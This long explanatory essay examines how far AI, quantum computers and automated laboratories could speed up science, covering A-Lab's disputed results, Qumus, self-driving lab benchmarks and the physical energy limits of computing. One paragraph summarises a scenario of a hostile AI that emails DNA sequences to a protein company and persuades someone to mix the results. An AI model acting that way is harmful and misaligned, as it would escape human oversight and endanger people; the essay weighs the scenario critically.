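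*The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of using quantum and ordinary computers on seven molecular models. It assumes that a quantum computer with millions of qubits would rent for $7,000 an hour, today's price for a machine with 36. Even at that price, ordinary computers were cheaper for six of the seven. The exception was FeMoco, for which the quantum calculation would take about 33 hours and cost about $232,000, while the ordinary one would cost anywhere from $24,000 to $400,000, depending on how the researchers extrapolated.

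A molecule's size turned out to be a poor guide to how hard it is to simulate. To compete with classical computers, a quantum computer would have to rent for 11 cents an hour when simulating a ruthenium catalyst with 100 orbitals, but could rent for $170 an hour when simulating an iron–sulphur cluster with only 36.

Koh and colleagues also found that a published energy for one form of the enzyme P450, which had seemed reliable, was wrong by about 20 kilocalories per mole because the program had converged to the wrong state. This error is a reason to want an independent check, but a quantum computer that started from the same wrong state could also give a wrong energy.

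Machine learning is improving the methods that run on ordinary computers. A neural network can represent the weight of each electron arrangement without listing every arrangement. *Transformer-Based Neural Networks Backflow for Strongly Correlated Electronic Structure* (2025) reached chemical accuracy this way on a cluster with two iron atoms, though other methods can already solve that cluster. Koh and colleagues cite a more ambitious calculation on FeMoco, which combined a neural network with random sampling and ran for 1.75 hours on 1,280 supercomputer nodes.

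Neural networks can also make small quantum computers more useful. Provazza, Knitter and colleagues at the quantum computer company IonQ trained a network on noisy measurements of a quantum state and used it in an ordinary simulation of a nickel-catalysed reaction (*Accelerating Quantum-Classical Auxiliary-Field Quantum Monte Carlo with Shadow-Trained Neural Quantum States*, 2026). The network corrected for the noise well enough to recover the energies a noiseless version would give, and it reduced the computation needed for the ordinary part by about 99%.

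### Would it help to design molecular machines?

More accurate energy calculations would help with some of the choices in mechanosynthesis. The estimated strengths of the two competing bonds in Cowie and colleagues' carbon-placing tool differ by only about 1.4 kilocalories per mole. That is barely more than chemical accuracy, so a small error could reverse the prediction of which bond is stronger. But their fuller simulation, run on an ordinary computer, predicted the outcome correctly.

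Most of the proposed tools and products are also made of carbon, hydrogen, silicon and germanium. These elements rarely cause the kind of trouble that iron does, although breaking their bonds can cause it too. For protein machines, the main uncertainty is how thousands of atoms move in water. Simulating that motion requires calculating a huge number of approximate energies rather than a few very accurate ones.

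The number of calculations is a problem even where accuracy matters. Each run of phase estimation gives one energy for one arrangement of the atoms, but a designer needs energies along the whole path of a reaction. At 1.1 hours per run, a thousand runs would take about 46 days. Zhai and colleagues call the lowest energy "only the starting point" for understanding how nitrogenase works.

A quantum computer may be most useful in this field for designing catalysts that contain metals. A protein machine might need such a catalyst to join building blocks into a stiff material. Chemists would still have to make the catalyst and fit it into a working machine.

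### Training and running AI models

Large AI models are a poor fit for quantum computers because they use so much data. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that the future quantum computer they consider could take in at most 1 gigabit a second, compared with 10,000 gigabits for a single ordinary chip. At those rates, a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters would take about four and a half hours to load onto the quantum computer and 1.6 seconds to load onto the chip. The quantum computer would probably have to reload much of that data many times, because each measurement destroys the quantum state that holds it.

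The state of 40 qubits has 2⁴⁰ weights, or about a trillion, so in principle it could hold a trillion numbers. But setting those weights to arbitrary values generally takes about a trillion operations. Measuring the qubits gives only 40 bits, so reading out all the numbers would require an enormous number of repetitions.

The same problem undermines a well-known quantum algorithm for solving large systems of linear equations, a common task in machine learning. The algorithm can be exponentially faster than ordinary methods, but Hoefler and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears if the computer has to load the equations from memory or output the full solution. The advantage could survive if a short formula generated the equations and the user wanted only a summary of the answer.

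Some other speed-ups have disappeared because researchers found faster algorithms for ordinary computers. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products, which seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary method. Two years later Ewin Tang found an ordinary algorithm that removed the exponential advantage.

Hoefler and colleagues place many methods for training AI models among the problems with only a quadratic speed-up, which would have the same crossover as Grover's algorithm. Doing the usual arithmetic on a quantum computer would be far too slow, since an ordinary A100 chip multiplies 16-bit numbers nearly 20 billion times faster than their hypothetical quantum computer. A new algorithm could change this, but it would have to need little data and offer much more than a quadratic speed-up.

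Quantum computers may be more useful to AI as a source of data. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) envisages them supplying very accurate energies to chemistry laboratories where AI plans the work. A machine that took 1.1 hours to calculate each energy would produce about 8,000 a year. That could be enough to correct a model trained on calculations that need less computing power, but not to replace those calculations.

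## AI-run laboratories and the time experiments take

A laboratory where AI plans the work still has to wait for furnaces to heat up and samples to react. How much this matters depends on how large a share of the project the waiting takes up. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, to work that people share with AI agents. For a research project, the formula is:

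overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*)

Here *f* is the share of the original time that nothing can shorten, and *s* is how many times faster everything else becomes. Suppose a fifth of the time is fixed physical work. Making the rest ten times faster makes the whole project 3.6 times faster, and making it 100 times faster makes the project 4.8 times faster. Even unlimited thinking speed would make the project at most five times faster. More AI workers could run more projects at once, but they wouldn't finish any single project sooner.

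### Shrinking the part that has to wait

The fivefold limit holds only if the physical work stays the same. A project might take 500 weeks, with 400 spent on thinking and 100 on week-long trials run one after another. If the thinking took no time, the project would take 100 weeks, a fivefold gain. If simulations then replaced half the trials, it would take 50 weeks, a tenfold gain. Running the remaining 50 trials ten at a time would reduce it to five weeks, a hundredfold gain.

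Some laboratories already run many trials in parallel. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes an OpenAI agent that directed robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Over several rounds, the agent tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, and its best result was a production cost 40% below a published benchmark. Testing one mixture an hour would have taken over four years.

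Parallel trials help much less when each trial depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a project needs ten week-long experiments, and each result determines which of ten possible experiments comes next. A laboratory could run the first experiment together with all ten of its possible successors. That would take 11 trials instead of two, and doing the same for each later pair would finish the project in five weeks instead of ten. Finishing in one week would take over a billion trials, because the tenth experiment alone has a billion possible versions.

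Experiments can run in parallel only if none of them needs what another produces. In Drexler's plan for nanotechnology, each generation of machines builds the next, so nobody could test the third generation before the second existed. An AI could shorten such a sequence only by getting each step right in fewer attempts or by making each attempt faster.

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) estimates that AI and robotics could make mainly physical tasks about 25 times faster. If physical work takes a fifth of a project's time and all of it sped up that much, the limit on the overall speedup would rise from fivefold to 125-fold. But the estimate comes from a model, and laboratories differ greatly in what slows them down.

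### Qumus and the sticky tape

*Qumus* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory at Princeton University that makes materials only a few atoms thick, and shows where the time goes in this kind of experiment. The best known of these materials is graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. Researchers usually make it by peeling flakes off graphite with sticky tape, pressing them onto a silicon chip and searching the chip under a microscope for a good flake.

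In Qumus, a language model acts as lead agent. It turns a request such as "Can you give me a graphene flake?" into a plan and gives the steps to four other agents:

- The project manager looks up earlier experiments and published recipes.
- The lab manager checks the stock and the instruments, using two overhead cameras.
- The device expert chooses flakes and works out how to stack them.
- The processing agent runs the robots.

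People wrote the basic commands, such as moving an arm or switching on a vacuum, and the agents combine these into longer procedures. One mechanism applies and peels the tape, two robot arms carry the chips, and an automated microscope searches for flakes. Motorised stages then line up the flakes to within a micrometre.

The researchers erased Qumus's records of earlier experiments and asked it for a graphene flake larger than 200 square micrometres. Qumus could vary the temperature, the heating time, how many times it pressed the tape down, and the peeling speed. Its first recipe nearly worked, probably because the language model had learned about graphene in training. Some later recipes did worse, so Qumus went back towards the better ones. The fifth run produced a flake of 245 square micrometres, according to Graphene-Info's *New embodied AI system realizes first AI-created graphene and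 graphene FET*. The five runs took just over four hours.

Qumus also made a graphene transistor in about 90 minutes, with 30 steps and 18 decisions. It peeled a flake of boron nitride, an insulator, stacked it on graphene it already had in stock, and lowered both onto metal contacts. Nobody intervened during the run, but people had made the contacts and supplied the crystals.

Qumus can recover from some failures. While it was making boron nitride, a researcher removed the chip without warning. Qumus detected through its cameras that the chip was missing and started a new one. Then an agent mislabelled the new material as graphene, so the search found no boron nitride. Qumus made another chip and succeeded. A more reliable language model would have avoided the second failure and saved a run.

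Most of the time went to moving parts, focusing the microscope and waiting for temperatures to settle. Shi and colleagues call the main bottlenecks "instrumental rather than algorithmic", so even a model that responded instantly would barely shorten a run. Choosing better recipes could help more, since finding the large flake on the first attempt instead of the fifth would have saved over three hours.

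### A-Lab and the materials that may not have been new

Making a material quickly is of little use if the laboratory can't identify it. Identification became the main problem for A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and scan the product with X-rays. Software compares the X-ray pattern with the one expected from the target material and, if they don't match, chooses another recipe.

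In November 2023, A-Lab's builders reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. According to Chemistry World (2024), the lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days, a total of about 360.

The chemists Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton soon challenged the result, concluding with their colleagues that A-Lab had probably discovered no new materials. They objected that the prediction software assigned every atom a fixed position, which makes the calculation much easier, whereas in many real crystals two kinds of atom share the same set of positions more or less at random. Palgrave said that two thirds of the predicted compounds were just ordered versions of known disordered ones. He also called the software's analysis of the X-ray patterns "very beginner" and said it had misidentified some products.

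Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data, which he argued confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The published correction supports part of each side's case. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand. They removed one compound that had mistakenly been in the software's training data, leaving 40 reported successes. They confirmed 36 of these and found the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended total as 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63%.

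A-Lab was therefore fairly good at making what its designers asked for, but the claim that it had made dozens of discoveries did not hold up. The experiments took 17 days, and the correction appeared more than two years after the original paper. Much of that delay presumably came from argument and peer review rather than laboratory work. Better AI could have caught the errors sooner, because the people who confirmed the 36 compounds used the same X-ray data.

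Scientific American reports that A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but gives no basis for the figure. The robots still stop when a rack jams or a sample spills. They can't always reset themselves, so the system messages a graduate student, who may have to fix the problem remotely.

### How many trials a good choice can save

The most useful overall measurement counts the trials that AI-run laboratories save. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, a review that appeared in a journal's first issue of 2026, collected results from dozens of studies. They define an acceleration factor:

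acceleration factor = trials a reference method needs ÷ trials the AI method needs

Both methods have to reach the same result, such as a catalyst of a given quality. The reported factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. They tend to be larger when the laboratory can vary more settings, because there are more possible combinations and a poor search wastes more trials.

The sixfold saving comes mostly from comparisons with trials chosen at random or spaced evenly on a grid, and a skilled chemist should do better than either. Only seven of the 33 listed factors come from new experiments run for the comparison. For most of the others, the program chose from results that people already had.

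The few comparisons with people are more informative. In a simulated search for the best temperature for making a material, experts needed 13 or 14 trials, about 1.3 times as many as the program's ten. In another study, 50 expert chemists and a program tried to improve the yield of the same reaction, which had many possible settings. The chemists were ahead for the first five trials, with yields 15% higher, but on average the program had overtaken them by the fifteenth. Within 50 trials it found the best possible conditions, which none of the chemists found.

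In the 500-week example, cutting the number of trials sixfold would reduce 100 trials to about 17. If thinking took no time and nothing else changed, the project would run about 30 times faster. Cutting trials by a factor of 1.3 would leave 77, and the project would be only 6.5 times faster under the same assumptions. The gain over human experts probably varies a lot between fields, and superhuman AI might choose trials much better than the simple statistical programs in most of these studies.

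When a lab can easily run many tests in parallel, testing every candidate can be faster than choosing a few carefully and testing them one at a time. *The convergent laboratory* describes equipment that tested 30 catalysts in two hours. If each test takes the full two hours, a program that finds the best catalyst in five trials, run one after another, would need ten hours.

Simulation can rule out many bad trials before laboratory work starts. *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026) tested this on NASICONs, a family of solids that conduct ions and might be useful in batteries. The researchers calculated how stable each composition was relative to the other materials its ingredients could form. An automated laboratory made 90% of the compositions rated as stable. Its success rate fell to 21% for compositions more than 41 thousandths of an electronvolt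 per atom from stability, and to zero beyond about 62. At the 21% rate, a laboratory would need 43 attempts to get nine successes, compared with about ten for the stable compositions.

Some failures still show up only in the laboratory. One in ten of the NASICONs that simulations rated as stable failed to form. The US National Research Council noted about nanofactory parts that showing something would be stable does not show how to make it. Predictions can also get the structure wrong, and Palgrave argued that A-Lab's did because they ignored disorder.

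### Physics problems that need no laboratory

AI has advanced much faster where a computer can check the work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring speciality would take considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write its own programs, got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost of under $3. Without web search, it got 46 right.

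The researchers at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong, but the experts later found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answers were correct. AI can already match or surpass the best specialists in this kind of work.

These calculations differ from building a machine. The physicist who sets the problem has already decided which laws apply and what to calculate, whereas someone who wants to deposit carbon on diamond has no complete description of the tip, the surface and everything that might contaminate them. A program can check the resulting number or formula at once. Most of the problems adapt a known method to a new case, such as repeating a five-dimensional calculation in four dimensions.

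The only problem GPT-6 Astra failed to solve in the main test was closer to that situation. The model had to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a researcher working out the physics behind slightly imprecise data. No other model solved it either, partly because of its wording, and a single problem is little evidence of a general weakness.

Mathematics is even easier to do entirely on a computer, because a program can check a proof line by line. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that if scientific thinking became abundant, all the work of mathematics could be done on computers, while other sciences would still need physical evidence. AI's record so far fits this. Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents have solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem about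 the equations of fluid flow.

But the same researchers report no notable breakthrough by autonomous agents in theoretical physics, which also needs little equipment. They suggest that agents are still poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a better one when the first is too hard. Waiting for experiments is therefore not the only thing holding AI back, and more capable systems could get better at choosing problems without faster laboratories.

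### Can intelligence find a way around the delays?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a middle position in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He listed five things that can limit what extra intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from human society, and the laws of physics. He expected these to hold AI back heavily at first, then less as AI found ways around them. He predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

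By Amdahl's law, that tenfold gain is possible only if the work that cannot be sped up takes no more than a tenth of the present total time. One reason Amodei gave for thinking this share could shrink is that clinical trials take so long partly because many drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a drug with three times the effect needs about one ninth as many patients. Better drugs designed by AI would therefore also be quicker to test.

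Qumus and A-Lab illustrate two of Amodei's limits. Heating and moving parts limited the speed of the work at Princeton, and at Berkeley the X-ray data left some products uncertain. Better tools could help in both cases, and AI could help design them. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for science, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence rather than by the number of experiments. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute, emphasized data more and cited AlphaFold's carefully curated training set. The two views are compatible, but Ringeisen's implies that measurements must often come before intelligence can help.

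Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a slower pace. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products across the economy. They expect adoption to take decades because organisations have to change how they work. They cite electricity, which did little for factories until owners redesigned buildings and production around it.

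Experience in laboratories gives some support to those who expect slow progress. Three years after its first results, A-Lab still needs people to clear jams. The head of Ginkgo compares laboratory automation today to Waymo's driverless cars five years ago. The drug company Roche says AI helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster, which is useful but far short of a tenfold speedup. However, their argument is mainly about how technologies spread. Slow adoption would delay the effects of molecular manufacturing more than its invention, because one well-equipped laboratory could build the first nanofactory without anyone else changing how they work.

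At the other extreme, Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than people do, because it would learn much more from each one. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky suggested that an ideal reasoner watching a video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. His scenario of a hostile AI requires correspondingly little physical work. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, then persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins.

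Ordering experiments by email is the most plausible part of that scenario. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes contract and automated laboratories that offer physical experiments much as a website offers a software service. How much the AI could learn from each result is more doubtful.

Information theory sets a minimum on how many experiments a search needs. Finding the right one of *N* equally likely options can take at least log *N* ÷ log *k* experiments, where *k* is the number of distinguishable outcomes per experiment. With a million possible recipes, that is about 20 experiments if each shows only success or failure, or two if each has a thousand distinguishable outcomes. Human researchers usually need far more than the minimum, so a superintelligence would have a lot of room to improve. It could also use existing knowledge to rule out most recipes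 before starting.

More careful analysis of A-Lab's existing X-ray patterns settled 36 of the 40 disputed cases without new experiments. In the other four, according to the correction, X-ray diffraction alone could not show whether the target material was present. A more intelligent system might have recognised this at once and chosen a better measurement, but someone would still have had to make it.

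Very rare failures are harder still to rule out by reasoning. Drexler's simplest assembler could tolerate about one error in 100 million operations. A laboratory would need about 300 million operations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a process was that reliable. At one operation a minute, that would take a single microscope tip about 570 years, or a thousand tips about seven months. A superintelligence could calculate the error rate instead, but it would first need enough experiments to know that its model included every important way the process could fail.

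## The least energy a computation can cost

An AI that replaces experiments with calculations needs energy to run them, and part of that energy has a physical minimum. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's Rubin chips, which went on sale in 2026, use roughly 25 million times that for one operation on 4-bit numbers, so physical limits seem to allow much more efficient chips. How much more efficient depends mostly on how many bits each operation erases.

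### Why erasing a bit gives off heat

Imagine a memory that consists of one gas molecule in a box with a partition down the middle. The molecule is on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. To erase the bit, someone has to put the molecule on the left without knowing where it started. They can take out the partition, push a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle, and put the partition back. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, with an average pressure of *kT* ÷ *V* in a volume *V*. Halving the volume slowly therefore takes this much work:

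work = ∫ (*kT* ÷ *V*) d*V* = *kT* ln 2

The molecule has the same average energy afterwards as before, so all of that work leaves the box as heat.

Erasing a bit of memory releases heat however well the machine is designed, because the laws of motion never turn two different starting states into the same final state. Erasure leaves the memory in one state whichever of the two it began in, so the difference has to survive in the motion of the surrounding atoms, and that extra disorder is the heat.

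Ordinary computers erase bits constantly. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* gives the example of adding 3 and 5. The computer keeps the 8 and discards the two numbers, and nobody can recover them from the 8 alone.

Physicists have confirmed the limit with microscopic particles, trapped ions and tiny magnets, according to *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025). The same paper measured cells of DRAM, the main memory in most computers, and found that they used more energy than the limit even with effectively unlimited time for each erasure. A DRAM cell can't start an erasure in thermal equilibrium, so slowing the erasure down isn't enough to reach the limit.

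Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, got much closer by storing a bit in a tiny whirlpool of current. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports that it uses an estimated five times the limit. But the bit works at −269°C, where the limit is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules of work to remove each joule of heat at that temperature, which cancels the gain, and real refrigerators need far more.

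### Forethought's estimate

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) turns the Landauer limit into an estimate of how much better chips could get. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls it a rough research note. The calculation has four steps:

1. At 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules each, one joule pays for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.
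2. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and produces one, so it loses at least eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate results.
3. The maximum is therefore about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
4. Chips in 2025 managed about 10¹³, which leaves a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The figure for present chips is still about right. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre full of Rubin chips. These imply 1.4 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule for training models and 2 × 10¹³ for running them. The higher figure probably counts some multiplications by values near zero, which the chip skips. Most chips in use are less efficient. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts the equivalent of over 15 million H100s, which would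 draw over 10 gigawatts and perform roughly 3 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule.

The ten erasures are much more doubtful. To erase so few bits, a multiplier would have to clear its intermediate results without erasing them, which ordinary circuits cannot do. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a standard 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders. The same layout for 8-bit numbers needs 64 AND gates and 56 adders, and each multiplication overwrites all 176 of their outputs from the previous one. A real chip also has to fetch the numbers and control the sequence of operations. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle, compared with about 4,800 in a bare 16-bit multiplier. A thousand erasures per operation is therefore a more realistic guess for a conventional design.

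Reliable switching also takes more energy than the Landauer limit of *kT* ln 2. The chance that heat will flip a switch by accident is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy that holds the switch in place. At the Landauer limit, that chance would be one half. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and if a tenth of them switch in each clock cycle, it performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. Limiting it to one accidental flip a day requires an *E* of about 55 *kT*, or 80 times the Landauer limit. Present chips turn all of that energy into heat at every switch, though a device could in principle recover most of it.

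| Bits erased per operation | Energy per erasure | Operations per joule | Room above 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Landauer limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 million-fold |
| 10 | 80 times the limit | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 38,000-fold |
| 1,000 | Landauer limit | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 30,000-fold |
| 1,000 | 80 times the limit | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 380-fold |

Changing only the number of erasures to 1,000 reduces the room for improvement from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 4.5. Also including the energy needed for reliability reduces it to about 2.6 orders of magnitude.

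### Wires, voltage and the size of transistors

That last figure is close to what Ho and his colleagues at Epoch AI found by a more detailed route. They studied CMOS, the technology in nearly all present chips, and estimated that it could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of an H100. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them. The wires take:

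energy = capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage²

**Capacitance**, the charge a wire stores per volt, has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. Thinner wires hold slightly less charge but resist the current more, which delays the signal. Better insulation could reduce capacitance by at most a factor of about four, and the best insulators are often too brittle to survive manufacturing.

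**Wire length** depends on the size of the transistors. An H100 charges roughly 240 nanometres of wire for each transistor that switches. At 0.7 volts, that takes about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 8,000 times the Landauer limit. In the industry's roadmap, the spacing between transistors falls only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037, although atoms are small enough that a spacing of a few nanometres might be possible.

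Lowering the voltage can save the most energy, because the energy used is proportional to the voltage squared. Going from 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut the energy twelvefold. But at room temperature, the current through an ordinary transistor changes at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts, so at the theoretical minimum supply of 36 millivolts, a transistor that was on would carry only about four times as much current as one that was off. Some circuits are most efficient at around 0.2 volts, because going lower would lose more energy to leaking current than it saved.

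Ho and colleagues give their estimate a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the room for improvement could easily be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. The top of their ranges is unreachable, because with every factor at its best value, charging one wire would take less energy than the Landauer limit, and that is far too little energy for a reliable signal.

The estimate also covers only the wires inside the arithmetic unit. Fetching a 16-bit number from a computer's main memory takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. AI chips use less memory energy per calculation by reusing each number many times, but a model that needs constant access to memory would gain much less than 200-fold.

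Rubin appears to have more room left to improve than the H100 did, about 340-fold in training, even though it is four years newer. One reason is that Ho and colleagues counted each of the H100's 16-bit operations as 16 operations on 4-bit numbers, a conversion that real chips don't achieve. Another is that Nvidia's figure for Rubin covers a whole data centre rather than the chip alone.

Improvements to transistors alone are now fairly slow. In June 2026 IBM announced a manufacturing process that is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one it unveiled in 2021 and could reach the market within five years (Lee 2026, *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*). That efficiency gain works out to about 11% a year. AI hardware as a whole improves by roughly 40% a year (Epoch AI, *AI energy use*), so much of the gain must come from other changes, such as using fewer bits per number.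 At 40% a year, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years.

Forecasts of such limits have a mixed record. In *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), Constantin calculated that GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040 if slow memory were the limiting factor, though she listed several ways around it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how to build one. The computer keeps every intermediate result, copies the final answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards. This returns its working memory to the blank state without erasing anything. Its circuits need gates that never lose information, such as the Toffoli gate, which quantum computers use for the same reason.

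Keeping every intermediate result takes a lot of memory. A computer can save memory by undoing results early and recomputing them later, but this takes more steps. Thumann and Soloveichik's *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026) finds the schedule that uses the least energy for a calculation in which each stage depends only on the one before. Suppose the memory holds four stages, and erasing a stage takes eight times as much energy as computing or undoing one. The best long-run plan advances four stages at a time, using nine reversible moves and one erasure. If each reversible move takes one unit of energy, that adds up to 17 units, or 4.25 per stage, compared with nine per stage if the computer erased every old stage. If erasing takes less energy than a reversible move, the best plan is to erase everything, so reversible computing is worthwhile only once reversible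 moves use very little energy.

Saving energy also requires going slowly. An ordinary chip connects a wire to the full voltage at once and loses about ½*CV*² as heat, where *C* is the wire's capacitance and *V* the voltage. If the voltage rises gradually over a time *t*, much longer than the wire's natural charging time *RC* (its resistance times its capacitance), the loss is only about:

heat = (*RC* ÷ *t*) × *CV*²

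The chip can then draw most of the charge back out and reuse it. But *RENESIS* (2026) explains that a circuit can recover the charge only if it also undoes the computation that put it there. So in practice, discarding a bit dissipates the full energy of switching a wire, thousands of times the Landauer limit.

Running a chip at half speed halves the heat per operation. Since the chip also does half as many operations a second, its power falls to a quarter. Two chips at half speed therefore do the same work as one at full speed, using half the energy. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), this suits AI because AI calculations can run on many chips in parallel.

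The second chip would cost far more than the electricity it saves, though. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Halving the electricity would save about $1,500 but require another $30,000 chip. Reversible computing would be worth it only if chips were much cheaper, power were much scarcer, or engineers could reduce the heat without slowing the computation.

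The best recent test is Ice River, a chip from the London company Vaire Computing. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in August 2025 it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. It combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers energy. The logic was deliberately simple, mostly adders and circuits that shift bits along, according to Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley in eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*. Michael Frank, who now works at Vaire, has estimated that reversible computing could eventually be up to 4,000 times as efficient as conventional computing, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025). A 30% saving shows that the principle works but is weak evidence for a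 gain that large.

*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) counts about a dozen earlier research programmes that made similar test chips, none of which led to a commercial product. He blames the inductors, the coils that hold the recycled energy between clock cycles, because they lose too much of it. He proposes superconducting inductors, which have to stay very cold. One layer of them could power a small chip that controls qubits inside a quantum computer's refrigerator, where even milliwatts of heat matter. A large AI chip would need hundreds of layers.

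### Logic made of moving molecules

Atomically precise manufacturing might provide better reversible devices. Drexler's *Nanosystems* describes a computer whose parts are sliding rods a few atoms wide. A rod's position represents 0 or 1, and a knob on one rod can block another from moving, which makes a logic gate. When the rods slide back, they return most of the energy to the springs that drive them. Drexler estimated that a gate would switch in a tenth of a nanosecond and lose less than 10⁻²¹ joules, about a third of the Landauer limit. This doesn't violate the limit, because the gate undoes its result instead of erasing it.

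A whole computer would be less energy-efficient, since it also has to reset some of its memory and each instruction uses many gates. Drexler's figure is 10¹⁶ instructions per joule, about 700 times Rubin's rate for 4-bit operations, though one instruction can do more work than one such operation. In 2018 Merkle, Freitas and several colleagues published a simpler design made only of stiff links and rotating joints. Simulations of molecular joints suggested that, at 100 million cycles a second, the joints could lose tens of thousands of times less energy than the Landauer limit.

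These designs show that the Landauer limit need not end progress, but their energy figures come from calculations about parts that nobody can make. A computer of this kind needs billions of stiff, precisely shaped parts, and laboratories have so far built chains of four carbon atoms. Software could improve the designs now, but AI would have to solve mechanosynthesis before anyone could measure the friction in such a computer.

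### Bounds that are even further away

Other physical limits concern speed rather than heat. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible energy needs at least this long to change into a completely different state:

time = *h* ÷ 4*E*

Here *h* is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A switch with only 10⁻¹⁹ joules could change state in about 1.7 femtoseconds, roughly 1/300,000 of an H100's clock cycle. Engineers run into limits from wiring and heat long before they reach this one.

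Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar bound in 1962, of about 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram of matter. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd used the Margolus–Levitin theorem to describe a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that performs about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed would require turning all its mass into energy, so it would resemble a small piece of a nuclear explosion. The limit is about 35 orders of magnitude above present chips, so nobody needs to plan around it.

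### Adding up the room for AI progress

Forethought combines its estimate for chips with two others. It measures all of them in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per joule × power supply

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 12 |
| Chip technology | about 6 |
| Chip production, with solar power on Earth | about 5 |
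| Chip production, with the Sun's whole output | about 14 |

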